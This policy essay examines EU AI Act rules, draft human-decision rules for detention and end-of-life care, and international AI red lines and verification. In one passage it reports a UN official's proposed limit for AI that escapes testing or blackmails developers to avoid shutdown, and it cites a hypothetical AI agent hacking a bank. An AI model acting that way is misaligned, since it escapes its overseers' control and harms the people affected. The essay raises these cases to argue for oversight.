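Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to anyone who believes that a significant decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers a defendant whose judge used a high-risk system to apply the law to his case. But the right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a patient can't invoke it against software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Nor does it apply where EU law already provides a similar right, so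 the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

#### Fines and dates

The European Union's *Article 99* (2024) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for deployers that break Article 26. These fines do not cover Article 86, so each member state must set its own penalty for refusing an explanation. Member states also decide how far to fine public bodies, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. A country could therefore exempt its courts and public hospitals from fines, while a private hospital would face the full amount.

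None of the duties in Article 26 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for courts and August 2028 for medical devices.

The postponement doesn't mention the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in another chapter of the Act. An Austrian government consumer manual published before the change (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect, so formally people may already have it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a court would have a respectable argument for refusing an explanation before then.

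The Act is more lenient towards old systems than new ones. If a system is already on the market or in use when the duties begin, the Act covers it only after its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed. A justice ministry that installs software in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply, and a private hospital with an old enough system may never have to. This gives institutions a reason to buy early and update little, neither of which is good for safety.

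The same regulation does require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The Commission could use them to recommend planted-error audits, which would be the quickest way to put Green's demand for evidence into practice in Europe.

### Two rules in full

Joseph wants every hospital to list in advance which decisions software may influence, much as football's rule-makers at first allowed video review in only four situations. Each of the two rules below does this for one decision, using the form described earlier, in which a decision (D) takes effect only if a condition (C) is met. The time limits are suggestions, and no legislature has adopted either rule.

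| | Pretrial detention | Withdrawal of intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Decision covered** | Any order that keeps a person in jail for more than 24 hours before trial, and any extension | Any step that ends life support for a patient whom doctors expect to die without it |
| **What the human must do** | A judge hears the defendant or his lawyer and records a provisional ruling with reasons. Only then does she look at any AI output. Her final order states whether the output changed her mind | A senior doctor examines the patient that day and writes a prognosis before looking at any AI prediction. A second doctor examines him separately and agrees. The senior doctor finds out what the patient wanted, from him, his written instructions or his family |
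| **Evidence kept** | The provisional ruling with its time, the AI output and the data behind it, the final order and a recording of the hearing, until all appeals are over | Both doctors' notes with their times, the AI prediction and a note of the conversation about the patient's wishes, for ten years |
| **Auditor** | Judges from another region read a random sample of cases. The data protection authority checks the software | Doctors from another hospital read a random sample of cases. The medical device regulator checks the software |
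| **Remedy** | A new hearing before a different judge within 24 hours, or release. The state pays for each day of unlawful detention | Life support continues until the doctors meet the condition. After a death, the hospital informs and compensates the family and stops using the software until outsiders have reviewed it |
| **Emergency exception** | None. A police officer can hold a suspect for the first 24 hours | None. The rule doesn't cover ending resuscitation, which the doctor leading the team decides |

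Both rules apply whether or not the court or hospital uses AI, so a hospital can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software is only a calculator. Under both, nothing irreversible happens if everyone is too busy to decide. The defendant goes free after 24 hours and the patient stays on the ventilator, so a machine's recommendation can never take effect just because no one responds, as it would if humans only had a veto.

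The detention rule requires a judge to detain people but not to release them, so a court could let software release people without a judge. Legislators could extend the rule to the release of violent defendants. An unlawful detention order leads first to a new hearing, because a judge's failure to record a provisional ruling is a poor reason to release a dangerous person immediately. The extra work is manageable. If a court issues 5,000 detention orders a year and the provisional ruling adds five minutes to each, the rule adds about 417 hours, or a quarter of one judge's time.

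A judge could still meet every requirement of the rule without thinking about the case. She could listen politely, enter "detain" each time and copy the reasons from the prosecutor's request. The visiting judges are supposed to catch this when they review the sample, since they can compare her reasons with the recording and notice that she never mentions anything the defence said.

The rule for intensive care needs stricter conditions, because no remedy can reverse a death. A hospital with 150 withdrawals a year can meet them, since the work takes 150 hours a year if each of the two doctors spends half an hour on a patient.

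In a decision to end life support, the prediction is the hardest part to audit. If software predicts that a patient will die and the doctors end life support, he dies, and the prediction looks correct even if he could have recovered. Auditors should look for patients who stayed on life support despite a hopeless prediction, perhaps because the family objected. If the software gave 200 such patients a 1 per cent chance of survival, about two should survive. If 14 do, either its estimates are far too low, or doctors and families noticed signs of recovery that it did not detect. In both cases, the hospital should stop relying on it.

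The rule also leaves a gap, because a hospital can let a patient die without ending any treatment, for example by not starting dialysis when his kidneys fail. Many doctors see little moral difference between stopping a treatment and not starting it. But if the rule covered every treatment that doctors don't start, it would apply to a vast number of ordinary decisions, and the second doctor would soon be signing without an examination. Extending the rule only to written orders to withhold life support from a named patient would close most of the gap.

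A disaster would put the rule under the most pressure. If two patients need the same ventilator, doctors may have to take it from the patient with worse prospects. The rule allows this, as long as two doctors examine that patient first. If a pandemic ward had only one doctor on duty, a government would want to drop the second examination. It would be more honest to require only one doctor from the start than to suspend a red line whenever it becomes inconvenient.

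### What auditors may see

Courts can refuse some kinds of inspection for good reasons. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires member states to put the data protection authority, or a body with similar guarantees of independence, in charge of supervising court AI. It also requires that this supervision "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities". Such an authority can check whether a risk score is accurate and whether the court keeps its logs, but only an appeal court can tell a judge that she should have rejected the score in a particular case.

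Statistics about individual judges fall between these two powers. If a justice minister can see how often each judge overrides a recommendation to detain, a lenient judge may worry about her promotion and start to follow the software. The audit would then cause the deference it was meant to detect. This is why the draft rule relies on other judges to read the cases. They could give each judge her own results in private and publish figures only for whole courts, although this would conceal very little in a court with two judges.

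The provisional ruling creates a similar problem. A defendant who suspects that the score decided his case would want to read the provisional ruling. But judges who know that the parties will see their first thoughts may write something vague or something they are sure to stick to, and the record then loses its value. If nobody outside the court sees it, the defendant can't use it. One compromise is to let the appeal court read the provisional ruling if the defendant claims that the score was decisive. The appeal judges could then tell him whether the final ruling differed from the draft without showing him the draft.

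In hospitals, the obstacle is patient privacy, because an auditor has to read the patient's notes alongside the AI's prediction to find out whether a doctor judged the case. Medical device regulators can demand a system's documentation and training data from its supplier, and the source code if everything else proves insufficient, but they must keep what they obtain confidential. These powers mostly cover the product rather than the doctor's decision.

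Removing the names doesn't always protect patients. If a small hospital's file describes a woman of 34 who died in March after a riding accident, many people in town could identify her. Under the draft rule, visiting doctors would therefore read the files inside the hospital, under the same duty of confidentiality as the staff, and take away only counts and anonymous findings. The family would still get the findings about their relative.

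Courts and hospitals can also use judicial independence and privacy as excuses to avoid outside scrutiny. If a hospital turns away every outsider to protect its patients, the public has to trust its own account of its reviewers. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI offers a partial way around this. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can ask the AI regulator for documents they need, and the regulator must request them from the supplier or the deployer if necessary. An equality commission could use this to find out whether doctors override the software less often for patients from one ethnic group, if the hospital recorded both the overrides and the patients' ethnicity.

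## Reaching and verifying an international agreement

A government can order a hospital to open its files to auditors. But if the government itself lets software decide who goes to jail, only other states can object. To do so, they need an agreement to appeal to and a way to find out what that government's courts are doing.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes a treaty with three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body that the member states appoint to oversee the treaty. The organisers didn't design this plan with courts in mind. Common rules would stop companies from moving to whichever country is most lenient. National governments would license advanced AI systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body would develop the audit methods and check companies in any country. It would be modelled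 on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

### The plan and the events of 2026

The organisers hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. These would have turned the companies' voluntary promises from Seoul into shared thresholds that governments could write into law. Instead, 86 states and two international organisations signed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Lrytas' *Po pasaulinio viršūnių susitikimo* (2026). It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and proposes a voluntary collection of safety tools, as Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports. Much of the rest concerns energy use, skills and wider access to AI.

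The organisers also wanted the Geneva Dialogue in July to produce a list of red lines, but on 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on them. "Where is the action?" he asked the Human Rights Council, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He suggested a limit based on behaviour, and considers an AI system "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

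At the UN General Assembly later that month, speakers brought up AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Council for common standards for testing models, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

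A declaration by Finland and Norway, which 22 countries adopted the same week, came closest to the joint statement on the organisers' roadmap. The signatories demand that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Companies would have to test advanced systems before deploying them and give independent evaluators enough access. But the signatories only propose to examine whether to create an international oversight body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a counterpart to the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open because some governments are wary of the UN. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the declaration, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

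On 23 November Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados with another appeal, asking states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wants the framework within a year and that it would include independent checks of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

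So five weeks before the campaign's deadline, states had not agreed on any red lines, and the UN was promoting something much softer. The new proposals mostly concern advanced AI systems and the companies that build them. The diplomacy largely no longer covered judges and doctors, whom Guterres had included under red lines in July.

### What governments want

The United States objects to international control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wants governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices.

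After hosting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, President Trump claimed that the United States leads China in AI by at least a year and gave that lead as a reason to keep AI development closed: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is a serious obstacle to inspecting AI companies, because an inspector who tests an unreleased model learns what the leading country can do. It is a much weaker objection to inspecting courts, because China would gain no advantage from knowing how often American judges overrule risk scores.

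China supports international rules, at least in general terms. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. But China did not join the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. Like the United States, it also declined to sign non-binding principles on military AI that 35 of more than 80 countries endorsed at a summit in Spain, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*.

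European governments want international rules but have not all backed the same text. The European Commission signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration and the German chancellor supports it, but France, Italy and Poland were not among the first signatories. France has its own text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He also said that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. If the EU imposed this condition, it could influence foreign companies without waiting for a treaty.

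Goldberg points out in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments, particularly those of rich and poor countries, may agree that AI is risky and still disagree about the risks. Developing countries often worry about being left out. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states have little say in rules that affect them. She wants AI companies to pay if one of their agents hacks a bank in her country, and she would make an emergency switch a condition of buying their products.

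Poor countries also have few people who could enforce an agreement. Gill cites a World Bank report that counts 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Guterres has proposed a fund to help, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's closing statement names no donors. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that models also perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Human review is therefore more valuable in clinics that use these languages, but those clinics are also the least able to provide it.

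#### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have accepted a narrow version of the rule that humans must decide. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary included the same point. The agreement was easy for both sides to accept because it didn't require inspections.

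Trump and Xi seemed to extend the principle when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. But this is the US account, and in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI must always remain under human control. Even Bessent's version is loose, because a person can be involved in a decision without making it, and each government can judge for itself which actions are major.

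### The autonomous weapons talks

In the same week, diplomats in Geneva tried to make human control over weapons a legal requirement. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and laser weapons. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. At the convention's previous review conference, in 2021, states sent the subject back to a group of experts and agreed only to recognise earlier principles, including that humans are always responsible for the use of such weapons, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

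Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed starting them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

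Opposition extended beyond these three. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran were open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites The Guardian. Britain, France and Germany had all endorsed the non-binding military AI principles in Spain. A government's support for human control in a declaration is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the same idea as law.

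The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. If all 100 supporters were members, they made up 78 per cent of the total and would have had enough votes under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 86. Before there was a final text, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Negotiators then argued over a few words until after four on Saturday morning.

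At UN talks on "killer robots", some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. States have until 2028 to work on a possible agreement, which may or may not be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate". The coalition has the better case, because the 2028 text will also need consensus, so the states that objected to "negotiate" can block it.

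Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the largest military powers. The Global Call cites the landmine treaty as proof that such coalitions can succeed. A ban without Russia and the United States would leave some of the most important developers of autonomous weapons free to continue, though it might make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell.

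A coalition of willing states would work better for courts and hospitals than for weapons, because a state that stays outside does little harm to the others. Poland has a reason to build autonomous drones if Russia builds them, but it loses nothing by keeping its human judges if Russia lets software sentence thieves. Willing states could therefore start before Russia or the United States agrees.

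Members would have less reason to hold each other to the rule than to an arms treaty. A state that cheats on an arms treaty risks provoking its rivals into doing the same, and this fear helps to deter cheating. But Poland can't credibly threaten to automate its own courts if Hungary automates some of its rulings. Pressure to comply would have to come from people inside the country or from an institution that can criticise governments.

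### What arms inspectors can verify

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. To check compliance, IAEA inspectors mostly keep track of nuclear material. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's records. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

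Counting is less reliable in a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error, so the agency also relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors who check declared material can also miss a secret programme, as they did in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the agency has therefore asked states to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

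The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 goes further. Its inspectors watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, everything that member states had declared. They also visit ordinary chemical factories, because many weapons ingredients also have peaceful uses. A state that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, and the accused state may not refuse. No state has ever done so, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. The convention also relies heavily on honest declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

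Governments managed to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which the Global Call also cites as a success, but they did not solve the problem of verification. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspection is hard partly because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector has to find out how its owners intend to use it.

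AI models are harder to count than plutonium because a company can copy a model in minutes, so inspectors cannot track them with seals and scales. A model's capabilities are easier to check than intentions, because evaluators can test before release whether it can carry out a cyberattack, or how much it helps a novice with dangerous biology. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already run such tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers grant them access voluntarily, and often for days rather than weeks. Researchers are also working on hardware and cryptographic methods that would reveal how much computing power went into training a model without revealing the model itself.

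These tests have gaps, and some participants in the interview study on automated AI research thought verification was hopeless. But before anyone comes to harm, the campaign can at least ask the right question, which is what the system is able to do.

### Why a rule on human decisions is different

Testing the software can't show whether a human makes the final decision. Two courts could buy the same bail software and use it differently. In the first, the judge hears each defendant for 20 minutes before she looks at the score. In the second, the judge signs whatever the software recommends. An evaluator would get identical results from both copies, because it is the second judge's conduct that breaks the rule.

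Testing before release can still confirm that the software allows human review, for instance that it can't issue an order without a judge's credentials. To find out whether the judge uses her power, inspectors have to look at real decisions she has made.

In one way this is easier than searching for hidden plutonium. A single secret factory can defeat a nuclear treaty, and an inspector who visits 99 of 100 sites may miss it. A government that automates its courts to save money will break the rule thousands of times. If a share *p* of all decisions breaks the rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one violation is:

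**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1 per cent of decisions break the rule, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. Four inspectors, each reading one file an hour, could read the sample in about two weeks.

This assumes that the government hands over a complete list of decisions. A ministry could leave out the automated ones, just as a state can leave a weapons stockpile out of its declaration. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the list with another record, such as that month's prison admissions.

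The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation from the file, which even auditors from the same country struggle to do. Foreign inspectors would also have to know the language and criminal procedure of every member state, because the rules for a proper bail hearing differ between countries such as Japan and Brazil, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is the same everywhere.

Patient privacy and judicial independence, which already limit domestic auditors, would also give governments respectable reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. A chemical company can protect a trade secret by covering part of its plant during an inspection, but an inspector can't judge whether a doctor considered a patient's illness if the hospital hides what the illness is.

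### What human rights bodies do instead

Human rights treaties have had this difficulty for decades, because unfair trials and ill-treatment also happen inside institutions that the state controls. Their main tools are government reports, individual complaints, court rulings and visits.

One of these treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, already contains a rule close to Guterres's. It requires the authorities to bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. More than 170 states have joined the covenant. Its drafters almost certainly meant a human judge or officer, so a state that let software alone order detention before trial would arguably be violating it already. The rule doesn't specify how much a judge may rely on a score produced by software.

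Enforcement of the covenant is mild. Governments report to a committee of 18 independent experts, which questions their representatives and publishes criticisms. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their state has accepted a separate protocol, and the United States has not. China signed the covenant itself in 1998 but has never ratified it.

#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

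The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues call it the only binding international treaty on AI. It covers AI in public bodies, including courts and public hospitals, but lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. It does not cover national defence.

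The convention requires states to provide effective safeguards, information and a way to complain when an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, but it does not require a human to make the decision. States must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A government could use this provision to reserve detention decisions for judges, but it could probably also comply by offering an appeal to a human instead.

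The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only the states that have ratified. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden, but would have to ratify the convention before taking on any obligations.

Each party to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and at intervals after that. It must also set up an independent domestic oversight body. The convention has no international inspectors and no court of its own, so governments will mostly describe their own conduct. The quality of their reports will depend on whether journalists, lawyers and the domestic oversight body can contradict them.

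The convention is open to states outside Europe, and eleven of them helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich countries. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. This may limit the convention's appeal to the governments that complained in Barbados about having no say.

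#### Courts and visits

People in Council of Europe states can also take cases to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. That treaty guarantees a fair trial, and a prompt hearing before a judge for anyone held on a criminal charge. The court's rulings bind governments, and a single case can force a country to change its law.

However, the applicant must first go through the domestic courts, so a ruling usually comes years later, too late to free someone wrongly jailed before trial because of software. Patients have less to rely on, because the European Convention on Human Rights contains no general right to healthcare.

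Any complaint system works only if the person affected knows what happened. A defendant who watches a judge sign an order has no reason to suspect that the judge never read the file. A patient may not even know that software was involved.

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee can enter any prison, police station or closed psychiatric ward in a member state without first receiving a complaint, and can speak with the people there in private. This lets its members look for ill-treatment that nobody has reported. In return for this access, the committee normally keeps its findings confidential until the government agrees to publish them.

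States could set up a similar committee of judges and doctors for automated decisions. Its members would read files and could also ask a judge about a defendant whose order she had signed an hour earlier. If she couldn't recall any facts about him, that would be better evidence of whether she had made the decision herself than her signature. She could prepare for an announced visit, so the committee would need the right to arrive without much warning. Governments accepted such visits to prevent torture, but it is much less clear that they would accept them for bail hearings.

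### The laws of twenty jurisdictions

An agreement would be easier to reach if many states already had similar laws. To find out whether they do, Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI, such as language models, in the European Union and 19 countries and territories as of 30 July 2026. The sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The researchers call these jurisdictions "AI middle-powers" because they influence how people use AI but host none of the leading developers.

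Only 22 per cent of the provisions identified are in binding law. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern uses of AI, 24 concern the capabilities of AI systems and 13 concern harmful results. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

The campaign's most urgent red lines have almost no precedent in these countries. Schwab and colleagues found a single prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks. No prohibition specifies a capability level at which it takes effect. Even where several jurisdictions address the same danger, their rules have little in common. On loss of control, for example, an Australian state asks about limits on self-replication, while India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national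 practice largely can't provide the basis for a binding agreement on red lines.

The outlook for Guterres's rule is mixed. It limits how AI is used, and states already know how to write that kind of prohibition. It also requires nothing from companies abroad. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers can't constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI domestically. A state can do this in its courts and public hospitals by instructing its own employees.

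But the researchers found just three prohibitions that concern AI replacing judges. The campaign's six subjects do not include the courts, though an expert meeting called the Seventh Athens Roundtable included "human rights and justice" in its list of seven.

Most of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. In 56 per cent of them, the text doesn't mention how anyone would detect a violation. In the rest, the regulated party usually monitors itself, and only 14 per cent, or about eight of the 127 prohibitions, identify another party to do it.

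Absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, are the least likely to name a method of detection. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 name none, mainly because they appear in criminal laws and ethical charters. The examples of the silent defendant and the unaware patient show that a ban on machine decisions can't rely on victims to report violations the way a criminal law can.

The study records what texts require, not what officials do, and it leaves out the United States, China and all military uses. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it misses rules on ordinary risk scores for bail or sepsis. One of its five authors works for The Future Society, which helps to lead the campaign, though the main finding is not favorable to the campaign's plans.

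Of 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law. The third is in Brazil's resolution on AI in the courts, which requires the judiciary to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours and provides for corrective action. The reports go to another part of the Brazilian state, so no one outside it has to be told. Willing states could adopt the same deadline for reporting to one another any decision that took effect without a judge or doctor.
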